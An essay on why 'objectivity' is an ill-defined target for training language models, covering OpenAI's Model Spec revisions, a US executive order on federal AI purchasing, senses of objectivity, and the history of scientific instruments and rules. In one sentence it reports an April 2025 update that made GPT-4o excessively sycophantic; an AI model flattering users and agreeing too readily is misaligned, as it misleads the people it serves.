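# Why machine objectivity is an ill-defined alignment target

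## What is asked for when AI is asked to be objective

An alignment target is a property that developers try to give an AI system in training and then test for. Objectivity is one such target. Developers and governments want it above all from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from large amounts of text. People ask these programs about abortion, immigration, taxation and war, as well as for plain facts. A slant too slight to notice in one answer might still matter across millions of conversations, so developers and governments ask for answers that are objective, neutral or unbiased.

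Officials and companies often use "objective", "neutral" and "unbiased" as if they meant the same thing. Neutrality means not favouring any side in a dispute, whether in aim, procedure or effect. A claim can be objective and still favour a side, as a correct vote count favours the winner. "Unbiased" also has technical meanings in statistics and machine learning that are unrelated to politics.

Critics say objectivity is an ill-defined target because nobody can train a system towards it, or test for it, without first settling questions that the word leaves open. Defenders reply that people distinguish fair accounts from slanted ones every day, and hold judges and reporters to that standard. Much depends on what exactly is being asked for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has publicly revised its version of the request several times since 2024, and the US government has written another into its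 purchasing rules.

### OpenAI's wording, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's wording is in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, first published as a draft in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists three layers: broad objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as complying with the law, and "default behaviors" for everything else. "Assume an objective point of view" was one of ten defaults, two lines above "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI meant the document to guide its researchers and the people who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Raters therefore had to be able to tell which of two answers was more objective.

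One of OpenAI's own examples shows how hard being objective can be. A user asks the model whether it knows that the Earth is flat. In the ideal reply, the model says that some people believe this, but that the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model is not there to persuade. The reply that OpenAI marked as worse declines to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception contradicted by well-established evidence.

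If "objective" means true to the facts, OpenAI preferred the wrong reply, since the one it rejected states the fact. If it means not trying to persuade the listener, OpenAI chose correctly, because the model has already reported the evidence once and pressing the point would be advocacy. OpenAI saw the difficulty and, in a note to the example, asked readers for comments on a model's responsibility not to reinforce misinformation and on "how factuality should be determined".

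A large revision followed in February 2025, with a new heading, "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) likened the model to a high-integrity human assistant who has to keep a balance. The assistant should not steer users "with an agenda", and should default to objectivity while remaining willing to explore any topic from any perspective. It should also clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. Objectivity and critical feedback conflict a little, because criticising a plan requires some idea of what a good plan would be.

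The revision also ruled out saying nothing, which is the easiest way of being neutral. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the relevant sentence: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". A chatbot that declines every political question treats the parties alike in one respect, but it also leaves each user with whatever they believed before, which suits some parties better than others.

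How firmly the objectivity rule binds depends on its place in a ranking. In the text of the February Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority:

- Platform rules hold whatever a developer or user wants.
- Developer-level defaults give way when a developer explicitly overrides them.
- User-level defaults give way to an explicit request from a user or a developer.
- Guidelines give way even to a hint. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has thereby lifted the guideline against swearing.

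The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the objectivity rule is a user-level default, while "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline. A user can therefore switch objectivity off, but must do so explicitly. This means a tester can't score a one-sided essay on gun control without seeing the request, because the essay is a lapse if the user asked for an overview but correct behaviour if the user asked for a debate speech.

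OpenAI also explained why it writes defaults, with politics as one of its two examples. A model that discusses politics has to reconcile a neutral stance with helping the user explore ideas freely. In theory it could work out how to do this from higher principles each time, but its behaviour would then be hard to predict, so OpenAI fixed an answer in advance. Predictability is a reasonable ground for a rule, but a company could have fixed a different answer on the same ground, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's answer is the one correct way to be neutral.

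TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. Under the revised Spec, a user can get help with starting a tobacco company, or with "legal insider trading", without the model raising ethical questions unprompted. The model will still not help forge a doctor's signature, because forgery is illegal, but the law doesn't determine whether an answer about a tobacco company should mention lung cancer. A writer can defend either choice as sticking to the facts.

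By July 2025 the slogan had become "objective by default". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) applied it especially to topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, where the goal was to help users explore multiple perspectives rather than give them a single answer. In the flat-earth example, by contrast, being objective meant reporting one scientific consensus. Offering several views suits a question about whether the state should raise inheritance tax, while reporting a consensus suits a question about the shape of the Earth. But someone has to sort questions into these two kinds before the rule can apply, and people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about whether the science is settled or the question is still open.

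OpenAI said in the same post that it was working on new tests of political bias, because most people do not ask ChatGPT to take a multiple-choice political compass test. It had also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. The section on measuring neutrality covers the scores that developers have since reported.

The Spec of 27 October 2025 tells the model to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming any "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress (OpenAI, 2025). It gives two examples in which a user thinks that television newscasters can read their thoughts. When the user shows no sign of distress, the approved reply is to ask about times when the newscasters did not mention anything related and to propose "exploring both sides". When the user is upset, the approved reply is to say that such experiences can be a symptom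 of stress and that a clinician might help. The evidence about newscasters is the same in both conversations, but the likely harm of leaving the belief alone differs, so the amount of even-handedness depends on a judgment about consequences. That judgment is probably a good one, but the model could not have reached it from the facts about newscasters alone.

The current version, dated 29 October 2026, is described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It regroups the company's guidance under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. Objectivity is not one of the five, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept it as one of some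 "stronger defaults" when it retired most of its detailed style guidance. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear.

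The ban on inferring a preference has to cover more cases than it might seem, because the same revision added a section on context. OpenAI now wants its models to use past conversations and memories to understand what a person intends and prefers. Suppose a model remembers that a user owns a small shop, and the user asks whether a higher minimum wage is a good idea. Starting with the effect on small shops would help this user, but it would also put one side's strongest argument first. The answer would be tilted even though the model inferred only that the argument was relevant, not that the user wanted to hear it.

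Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the two philosophically and practically similar. User-level principles still yield to an explicit request. Mowshowitz considers the five values good but says they often conflict, so the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. His main new complaint is that many of the worked examples have "overdetermined answers": several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do when principles conflict. One would expect such conflicts on contested political questions. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reported, and has invited the public to say where it disagrees with the balance.

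OpenAI is no longer the only developer to write such rules down. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observed that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them. These documents can also openly state the standpoint from which a model answers, a use that competes with neutrality and is discussed in a separate section below.

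### The wording of the US government

On 23 July 2025, eight days after OpenAI's post on "objective by default", President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy.

The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires a model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output, unless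 the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

A company trying to comply with these lines would face several problems. Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict when the evidence on a factual question favours one party. The only example of a dogma is one the administration opposes, so vendors have to guess what else counts, including whether any of the administration's own views do. The word "intentionally" also makes compliance hard to test. Two models could give identical answers, one because its developer wanted them and the other because they were common in the training text. Only the first developer would have broken the rule, but testers couldn't tell from the answers which developer that was.

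The exception for judgments that users can find out about is less strict than the rest of the order, because it lets a vendor have a slant if the vendor discloses it. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget to accept documents such as a model's specification or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation) as disclosure. The office issued its guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts.

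Industry objected that the principles were too vague to carry out. Procurement contracts normally contain some vague words, like "timely" and "workmanlike", which courts can apply because trades have customs. A judge can ask other builders what workmanlike plastering looks like. Chatbot makers have no such customs for what counts as a neutral answer about affirmative action, and the people a judge might ask would split along the lines of the dispute.

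In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, moved partway towards the objectors' position. It dropped most of the earlier wording from its contract clause, which now calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Unlike a promise of a neutral model, a promise of reasonable efforts is broken only if the contractor did not try. Officials can check this from records of the tests it ran, the complaints it answered and the faults it fixed, so the new clause is easier to enforce. But the contractor still has to decide which changes would make a model more objective.

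The Pentagon issued guidance the same month. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition rather than purchasing, requested comment in 2026.

### What the word can mean

Some researchers would drop the word "objectivity". Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, judged it "not a coherent enough concept to be useful" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He also rejected two possible replacements. A machine trained to have no effect on what people believe would lie to them to stop them from changing their minds, and a machine that made only true statements could still deceive. Stray proposed instead that, on a controversial topic, as many people as possible from each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should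 approve.

That verdict on the word may be too harsh. People use "objective" in at least five ways, and each is clear enough by itself.

Sometimes "objective" means *true of the world*. The Earth is roughly a sphere, whatever anyone believes. Sometimes the word means *free of personal judgment*, as when a turnstile counts a museum's visitors and nobody has to judge how full it looks. A description can also be *independent of any one perspective*. "The church is north of the river" is true wherever the speaker stands, unlike "the church is on the left." A result can be *fixed by a public procedure*, as when a town gives a contract to the lowest bidder under rules it published beforehand. And a finding can be objective because *independent inquirers agree* on it, as when laboratories with different equipment measure the same mass for the electron.

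These properties cause trouble because one can be present without the others. A jammed turnstile uses no judgment but gives a false count. Published rules that award a contract to the lowest bidder may select the worst builder. Most geologists of the early twentieth century agreed, wrongly, that the continents do not move. Conversely, an experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may be right, even though no procedure captures that judgment and a colleague would not have reached the same diagnosis.

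OpenAI and the federal government have drawn on nearly all of these senses. The first reply in the flat-earth example appeals to agreement among scientists. "Without an agenda" is about freedom from personal judgment, or at least from personal aims. "Explore multiple perspectives" is about not being tied to one perspective, and "truth-seeking" is about finding what is true. When OpenAI points users to the published Model Spec to check whether a puzzling answer was intentional, it relies on the idea of a public procedure. A developer who trains a model towards "objectivity" without choosing among these senses will get whichever one the raters had in mind, which may differ from rater to rater.

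"Biased", the usual opposite of "objective", has three meanings. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well, such as a straight line over a wiggly curve through the same points, and the term implies no fault. Statistical bias is the gap between an estimator's average value and the true value, as with a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high on average. Unfair bias is a difference in how a system treats people or positions that violates some standard of fairness. A chatbot is not necessarily unfair just because every learning system has an inductive bias, and the fact that a statistician can sometimes remove all statistical bias from an estimate does not show that an engineer could remove unfair bias from a political answer.

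### A working test

To say that a target is ill-defined is itself a vague charge until someone says what a well-defined one would be. This reference uses a working test of its own, which comes from none of the sources above. A target is well-defined if it meets three conditions:

1. It names a standard, so that one can say what a system would have to do in order to hit it.
2. Some system could meet the standard.
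3. Competent people who measure the same system against the standard reach the same verdict.

"The program never makes an illegal move at chess" passes. The rules of chess are the standard, ordinary programs meet it, and any two referees who review the same games will agree. "The model gives the boiling point of water at sea level to the nearest degree" also passes. "The model is objective about abortion" does not pass as written, because it names no standard. Someone could supply one, such as giving equal space to each side's arguments. The second and third conditions would then apply, and a measurer would want to know how many sides there are and whether equal space means equal words or equal strength.

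The third condition is the hardest to meet, and OpenAI ran into this difficulty in its own work. It built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model that ranks several answers by how well they fit the Spec. The company warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the ranking will vary with the model that does the judging. As an example, it gave a sentence telling the model to generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers can interpret in many ways that could in practice lead to different rankings. The Ranker had also been trained earlier on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

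The same work offers some support for objectivity as a target. When GPT-5 acted as the Ranker, its rankings mostly matched the views of the people OpenAI consulted. Such agreement is worth having, and a developer can train towards it. But the result does not show that the agreement would hold on contested questions, or that a ranker trained differently would have matched a different group of people.

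Outside auditors face a similar mixture. *SpecEval* (2025) described OpenAI's Spec as ranging from explicit safety constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, to more subjective traits, such as expressing empathy or "rational optimism". Objectivity seems to lie between the two. Auditors can identify a false date or an unprompted endorsement of a candidate with little argument, but they may well disagree about whether an answer gave one side the last word on purpose. Even a clear standard does not guarantee good behaviour. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree), although the Spec prohibited sycophancy.

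The third condition should allow measurers to differ by a margin they can state beforehand, since even two good thermometers differ in the last decimal place. A target that fails the test now may pass later if someone makes the standard more precise. A target that fails can still be worthwhile. People are right to want "be kind," for example, though it would fail too. But without a clear definition of success, a developer cannot tell whether a round of training helped, and a government that has bought an "objective" system cannot tell whether it received one.

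Later sections apply the test to each way a machine might be free of judgment. The oldest, which does not involve language, is the hope that a device could record nature with no observer in between.

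## Instruments trusted because no one had to judge

In the nineteenth century, many scientists hoped that a device could record nature without an observer's judgment interfering. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces the history of that hope through scientific atlases, the picture books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learn what the objects of their field look like. No two livers or orchids are alike, so atlas makers have to choose which one to show and from what angle. They defended their choices in prefaces, and these defences changed a great deal over two centuries.

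*Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 2007) describes three ideals that makers of scientific atlases followed. Under truth-to-nature, an artist guided by a scholar drew an idealized type. Under mechanical objectivity, a device made the record and the observer tried not to interfere. Under trained judgment, experts once again interpreted what was recorded.

### The perfected type

Bernhard Albinus, a professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an influential atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. To make the drawings accurate, he cleaned a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the position of its hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. The artist looked at the bones through two grids, one about four feet from the skeleton and the other about forty, and copied what he saw square by square.

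Yet the finished engravings do not show that skeleton. Albinus had picked a male skeleton of medium height and good proportions, and where it still fell short he "mended" it in the picture, as a portrait painter leaves out a blemish. He saw no conflict between the grids and the mending, because his subject was *the* human skeleton, which no single skeleton fully embodies. Goethe's sketch of an archetypal plant, the *Urpflanze*, had a similar purpose. Galison points out in *Scientific Forms of Sight* that no real plant looked much like it. But Goethe was aiming for truth, and that meant leaving out the imperfections of individual plants.

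Idealizing solved a real problem, because a student who learned anatomy from a faithful picture of one skeleton with a cracked rib might take the crack for part of the human body. But readers of Albinus can't tell which features he saw and which he improved, and his idea of an improvement did not come from anatomy alone, since he assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. By 1869 the botanical illustrator Walter Fitch was joking about the pressure on artists, warning that anyone who correctly drew an abnormal orchid might upset "some favourite theory" of a specialist, who would then doubt the artist's honesty.

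### Recording without intervening

Atlas makers of the later nineteenth century came to see this kind of judgment as a temptation and put their artists under mechanical controls. The German anatomist Johannes Sobotta had photographs enlarged to the size of the planned drawing so that the draughtsman would have no room for "subjective alterations". Scientists also distrusted themselves. Hermann Pagenstecher and his co-author admitted in their 1875 atlas of the eye that their own ideas had often slipped into the pictures.

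Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist, had already taken this restraint a long way in the 1850s. Galison describes his practice in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science*, edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou (2015). Funke drew the yellowed edges and distorted corners he saw through his microscope, although he knew they came from the optics and the sample. Correcting them would have produced a better picture of the crystals but a less faithful record of what he saw.

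These scientists liked machines because a machine had no theory to protect. The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who built devices that traced a pulse or a breath as a curve on paper, praised them in 1878 as patient and exact observers. He hoped their curves would replace words, which he thought were poorly suited to exact measurement. The modern belief that machine learning needs no theory, discussed in a later section, is a similar hope.

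Daston and Galison found that scientists valued the photograph because the camera seemed to take human agency out of the process: "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude, lay at the heart of mechanical objectivity." Many drawings and paintings resembled the object better than early photographs, which were black and white, often blurred, and full of accidental detail that a reader's own specimen would not share.

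The German researcher Erwin Christeller made this preference explicit in a 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs. He granted that drawings had many advantages over photographs and knew that his colour process was crude, but he chose photographs because he thought them far superior as proof. He also left the torn fibres at the edges of his tissue slices in the published pictures, to show that nobody had tidied them up. In a 1901 atlas of the spinal cord, Alexander Bruce had left out even the lines and marks that would have helped readers identify the structures. He did so to avoid interfering with the pictures, although this made the atlas less useful for teaching people what to look for.

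### Worthington's splashes

The British physicist Arthur Worthington discovered how far his own eye had misled him. In an 1894 lecture printed as *The Splash of a Drop*, he described nearly two decades of work on what happens when a drop of liquid hits a surface. The stages of a splash pass too quickly to tell apart in ordinary light, so he worked in near darkness and lit the splash with a single electric spark.

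To time the spark, he released the drop and a small ivory ball at the same moment. The ball struck a plate and broke an electrical contact, which set off the flash. Lowering the plate delayed the flash. After a fall of one foot, lowering it by a quarter of an inch showed him a stage about 0.0026 seconds later. He drew the image the flash left on his eye, repeated the experiment with an identical drop as often as he needed, and then moved on to the next stage. One series shows a drop of mercury landing on glass in thirty stages, all within about a twentieth of a second. The drop spreads into a disc and shoots out about 24 rays, which join in pairs to make a neat ring of twelve lobes.

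In the few weeks before the lecture, Worthington and a colleague, R. S. Cole, managed to photograph splashes. The photographs confirmed many details of the drawings, but the rays and arms were much less regular than in the drawings.

Worthington gave two explanations, the first of which was selection. Looking back through his original drawings, he found many lopsided splashes that he had rejected when compiling the sequence, because no irregularity recurred in the same form. What remained in his mind was an ideal splash, an "Auto-Splash", that might never happen. The second explanation was perception. A person who sees a nearly regular star for an instant can attend to only some of its rays. Worthington thought that observers pick a part where the rays are evenly spaced, imagine the rest, and attribute a missing ray to a poor view. He tested this by flashing one of his photographs on a screen.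 Most people called the figure symmetrical and were surprised when they examined it in steady light. On several occasions he had also watched a splash while Cole's camera recorded it and noted "quite regular", but the photograph later showed that it wasn't. He added that the total darkness required for photography made it hard to observe well.

The symmetrical drawings were still useful. Worthington explained the lobes by surface tension, which makes a ring of liquid break up into evenly spaced drops, and a symmetrical picture shows that tendency more clearly than any single splash. People may prefer the drawing if they want to know the general pattern, but they need the photograph to find out what one drop did, so a request for an "objective picture of a splash" doesn't specify which to make.

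### What the camera left to choose

Worthington had warned his audience that his drawings were "not a mechanical record". The drop wobbled as it left its holder, sometimes landing flat and sometimes stretched, so he had to draw each stage many times and pick out a consecutive series, guided by his theory of the motion. The photographs removed part of this work, but they brought choices of their own:

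- **What to photograph, and from where.** For some series the mercury fell directly onto the photographic plate. The resulting shadows gave the outline where the drop touched the plate, but nothing of its shape above.
- **Exposure.** The spark Worthington had used for drawing lasted four or five thousandths of a second when it was bright enough for a camera, so the picture blurred. He changed to a spark that probably lasted less than ten millionths of a second.
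- **Which pictures to print.** He left several stages of a milk splash out of the published series because he couldn't reproduce them satisfactorily.
- **How to print them.** Most readers of the book saw engravings made from the photographs, so an engraver's hand again stood between the drop and the page.

Other makers of mechanical images faced similar choices. Christeller kept torn edges but removed dust and crack lines, and he supervised the photographers and colour engravers throughout the printing. Somebody had to decide which flaws belonged in an honest image. Sobotta cut up photographs of two or three specimens and joined the pieces, because too much precision would have brought every accidental flaw into the drawing.

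Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, also hoped to mechanize the choice of a type. He exposed one photographic plate to many portraits in turn to produce a composite face of a group, such as violent criminals, without an artist's help. The camera averaged the faces, but Galton had to decide whose portraits belonged in the group and how long to expose each one. Daston and Galison conclude that although scientists kept hoping the next technique would rid atlases of judgment, none ever did.

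### Why specialists went back to judgment

An anatomist could compare a photograph of a hand with the hand, but nobody could look inside a living patient to check an X-ray. Rudolf Grashey, a German doctor whose atlas of normal X-rays appeared in 1905, knew that the images differed from anatomy in regular ways. They missed some parts of the body and showed some shapes that matched nothing a surgeon would find. A small movement of the X-ray tube could make one outline vanish and another appear. The images also flattened a solid body into two dimensions, and radiographers had to X-ray skeletons with metal tags on the bones to learn how this distorted the anatomy.

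The hardest problem was deciding what counted as normal. An unusual bone may be a sign of disease or a harmless variation, and a doctor cannot tell which from one image. Grashey could not draw a perfected type, as Albinus had, because he was committed to mechanical records of individuals. So he printed examples of rare but healthy variations, which he compared to wanted posters. The reader, rather than the atlas maker, now had to decide what was typical, and a doctor who had studied the examples would be less likely to diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

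Surgeons in the United States had a more practical worry, because patients were suing them with X-rays as evidence and juries tended to believe that a photograph shows only what exists. One doctor complained that "the ray has many tricks". Some surgeons wanted sworn witnesses to testify to how the patient and the equipment had been positioned. In 1900 the American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves. X-rays had removed the artist's discretion, but radiographers and lawyers still had theirs, and a court could no longer see whose judgment it was relying on.

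By the middle of the twentieth century, some atlas makers were openly asking for judgment. In 1941, Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. An electroencephalograph draws its traces automatically, yet the Gibbses wrote that readers needed a "seeing eye", which comes only from long familiarity with the material. They hoped to train readers to use "subjective criteria" to diagnose at a glance what others had taken hours to find. They recommended measurements wherever these would work, but believed that for complex patterns a practised eye was often better than any single number or even a group of them.

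According to Edge's *Epistemic Virtues*, particle physicists borrowed the atlas from doctors but treated an image outside the normal range as a possible discovery rather than a sign of disease. The staff who scanned pictures from bubble chambers, devices in which particles leave visible tracks, studied the atlases and reported anything strange to their superiors. A mechanical record of every track would have been useless to them without a way to tell new variations from familiar ones.

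Albinus's ideal relied on his own rare experience, whereas the Gibbses thought ordinary specialists could learn trained judgment from a book and practice. But a trained expert often cannot give reasons that an outsider could check. A hospital can still give the same traces to two trained readers and see whether they agree and whether later events confirm their readings. The evidence for a reading is then the readers' record of success, since the picture alone does not justify it.

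### The thermometer and its circle

Making a thermometer's scale requires an assumption about how its fluid expands, although the finished instrument seems to leave less room for interpretation than an X-ray because anyone can read a number off it. The usual method is to mark the height of the fluid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the distance into a hundred equal parts. These parts stand for equal steps of temperature only if the fluid expands evenly. To check that it does, an experimenter would have to compare the fluid's volume with its temperature at many points, which requires a thermometer already known to be right.

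The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang sets out the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Scientists want to know a quantity X, here temperature, that they cannot observe directly. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, here the volume of a fluid, using a law X = f(Y). To test the law, they need values of X obtained some other way, but every other way relies on a law of the same kind.

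This was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different fluids can match at 0 and 100 degrees but give different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. In the eighteenth century, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right fluid by mixing weighed amounts of hot and cold water. Equal weights at freezing and boiling point ought to settle at 50 degrees, and mercury came closest to the values he calculated. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and he couldn't confirm that without a thermometer.

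In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by requiring only that those of the same type agree with one another all along the scale, because a thing cannot have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures because the kinds of glass expanded differently. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so Regnault adopted air. The test let him reject some types without first assuming which one was right, but it could not prove that air expands evenly, since thermometers of one type may all be wrong in the same way.

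Chang calls the longer process "epistemic iteration". People began by trusting their sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that fluid in a tube generally rises as things get warmer. They then came to trust the tube over the hand, for instance when the same lukewarm water felt warm to a hand fresh from cold water and cool to a hand fresh from hot water. They used later instruments to correct earlier ones in the same way, and eventually the theory of heat let them define temperature without relying on any one fluid. The circle does not make temperature arbitrary, because practitioners tested their provisional judgments about which standard to trust against results that could have contradicted them.

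### Results that travel

Worthington's camera protected him from most observers' tendency to see a tidier pattern than is there. Scientists also wanted protection from the ways in which observers differ. *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* (Daston, 1992) calls freedom from these differences "aperspectival" objectivity, and argues that people confuse it with mechanical objectivity although the two have separate histories. Philosophers such as David Hume and Adam Smith developed the aperspectival ideal for judging art and conduct. Scientists adopted it only in the mid-nineteenth century, when their work came to depend on exchanging results with strangers in other countries.

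To time a star, an astronomer pressed a button when it crossed a wire in the telescope. Eager observers pressed a little early and cautious ones a little late, each by a fairly constant amount. An observatory could work out each person's habit and subtract it, a correction known as the personal equation. This correction removes only what is peculiar to the observer and leaves their judgment in place. A photograph may remove the judgment but keep what is peculiar to a single viewpoint. As Grashey knew, an X-ray taken from another angle can look like a different body.

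Marey's pulse recorder met both ideals. An experienced doctor could feel subtle differences in a pulse but could not describe them usefully to another doctor. With the recorder, a nurse or technician could produce a curve that anyone could compare with one from another city. Governments pursued a similar advantage with rules and numbers.

Daston considers skill the main loss. If any observer must be able to replace any other, the work has to be something the least skilled observer can do. Scientists also stopped reporting details too particular to compare, such as whether the observer had a cold or the telescope was wobbly, though some of those details would have helped readers judge the result.

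The older practice of weighing each witness had drawbacks too. The Paris Academy of Sciences once failed to reproduce the glowing barometers of the mathematician Johann Bernoulli, even after following his instructions exactly. Its secretary blamed the oddity of nature rather than doubt so eminent a man. The academy also dismissed many reports of stones falling from the sky when the witnesses were illiterate peasants, who turned out to be right about meteorites. In both cases, the academy would have done better with an ideal that disregards who the observer is.

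### Objections to the three-stage history

The history above rests mostly on pictures. In a largely admiring review of the 2007 book, American Scientist (2008) noted that social scientists and physicists pursued objectivity by other means, and that historians have found statistical methods just as important as images. That year, the two historians replied to critics that they had used atlases as an index of wider changes in science, not to write a history of atlases. If so, the same three ideals should appear in other scientific objects.

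In 2004 Daston argued that type specimens, to which biologists attach the names of species, passed through the same stages. The fit is doubtful. Early naturalists gave a name to whatever specimen or group they thought most typical, so a name could move when opinions changed. In 1837 the entomologist John Westwood proposed fixing the name of a genus to the species that its original author had considered typical. He wanted to stop arguments about names, not to restrain anyone's interpretation of nature. His proposal resembles mechanical objectivity in replacing judgment with a rule, but it left naturalists as free as before to judge where one group ended and another began.

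The stages also don't follow a neat order. In 1733, well before mechanical objectivity is supposed to have begun, William Cheselden's artists drew bones with a camera obscura, a box that projects an image onto paper. Christeller was still defending torn edges two decades after Grashey had asked doctors to interpret. American Scientist pointed out that modern field guides to birds still show an idealized member of each species. In the chapter edited by Padovani and colleagues, Galison accepts much of this. He calls his own summary an oversimplification and says that mechanical objectivity supplemented the older ideal without eliminating it. On that reading, all three ideals are still available to scientists, which makes the history more believable.

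The 2007 book also describes "structural objectivity", whose followers trusted only abstract logical relations and distrusted every image, including photographs. Critics raised a deeper objection, asking why two ideals so opposed to each other should share a name. The historians answered in 2012 that objectivity always opposes some aspect of the self, though not always the same one. That may well be true as history, but it is incomplete as an instruction, because a person told to be objective still has to learn which aspect of the self to suppress, and suppressing one can mean relying more on another.

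### What the instruments achieved

Instruments made observations easier to repeat and check. Regnault could compare air thermometers across the whole scale, and two doctors who disagreed about a pulse could look at the same curve. A record also outlasts its maker's theory. Around 1900, palaeontologists began to print mechanical images of fossils with all their imperfections, partly so that readers could compare the author's description with the specimen.

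The camera also revealed a mistake that Worthington would probably never have found by looking harder. He had chosen the liquid, the spark and the plates, but none of those choices made the splashes lopsided, so the photographs could still show him that he was wrong. An instrument can be a good check on a particular hope or expectation even if it depends on human decisions in every other respect, as long as those decisions don't favour the expected answer.

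Agreement between instruments is a more useful target than freedom from judgment. The standard "a record that involves no one's judgment" fails the second condition of the working test because no camera or thermometer has met it. "Air thermometers of this design agree to within a stated margin between 0 and 100 degrees" meets all three conditions, but it is a weaker claim, since thermometers that agree may still share an error.

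## Rules and numbers in place of expert judgment

Officials have to estimate the benefits of a proposed dam, since no camera can record them before it is built. Many have tried to use a fixed calculation so that the answer won't depend on who does it. Their aim resembles that of mechanical objectivity, but they rely on a rule instead of a device such as a camera.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that professions bind themselves to such rules, instead of relying on experience, when outsiders distrust them. He restates the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), saying that people who know one another's work can settle questions through shared skill and unspoken understanding, but strangers want a method they can inspect.

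If Porter is right, the strictest rules should appear in weak and exposed fields rather than in the most advanced ones. The history of statistics fits this prediction. Psychologists and medical researchers adopted formal rules of statistical inference before physicists did. Within psychology, the rules entered mainly through educational testing and parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that its researchers needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. Although statisticians disagreed, often vehemently, about which methods were right, psychologists and sociologists wrote textbooks that blended rival schools of statistics and taught the result as the one correct way to analyse data.

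American accountants wanted more freedom. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. Government regulators feared that without standard categories, investors would lose confidence in accounts, and the regulators largely won. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

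British actuaries, who work out what a life insurer must hold to pay future claims, kept more of their discretion than accountants did. In 1853 a parliamentary committee investigating unsound insurance companies wanted a uniform test of solvency. Leading actuaries resisted, arguing that no formula could replace an experienced actuary, because two companies with similar figures might have insured people of very different health. Actuaries kept their discretion because they had enough standing for powerful outsiders to accept their word, not because their work was less suited to numbers. They used at least as much mathematics as accountants.

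### The Army engineers and the value of a dam

Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds river and harbour works, developed it before economists took much interest. According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and didn't check the arithmetic closely.

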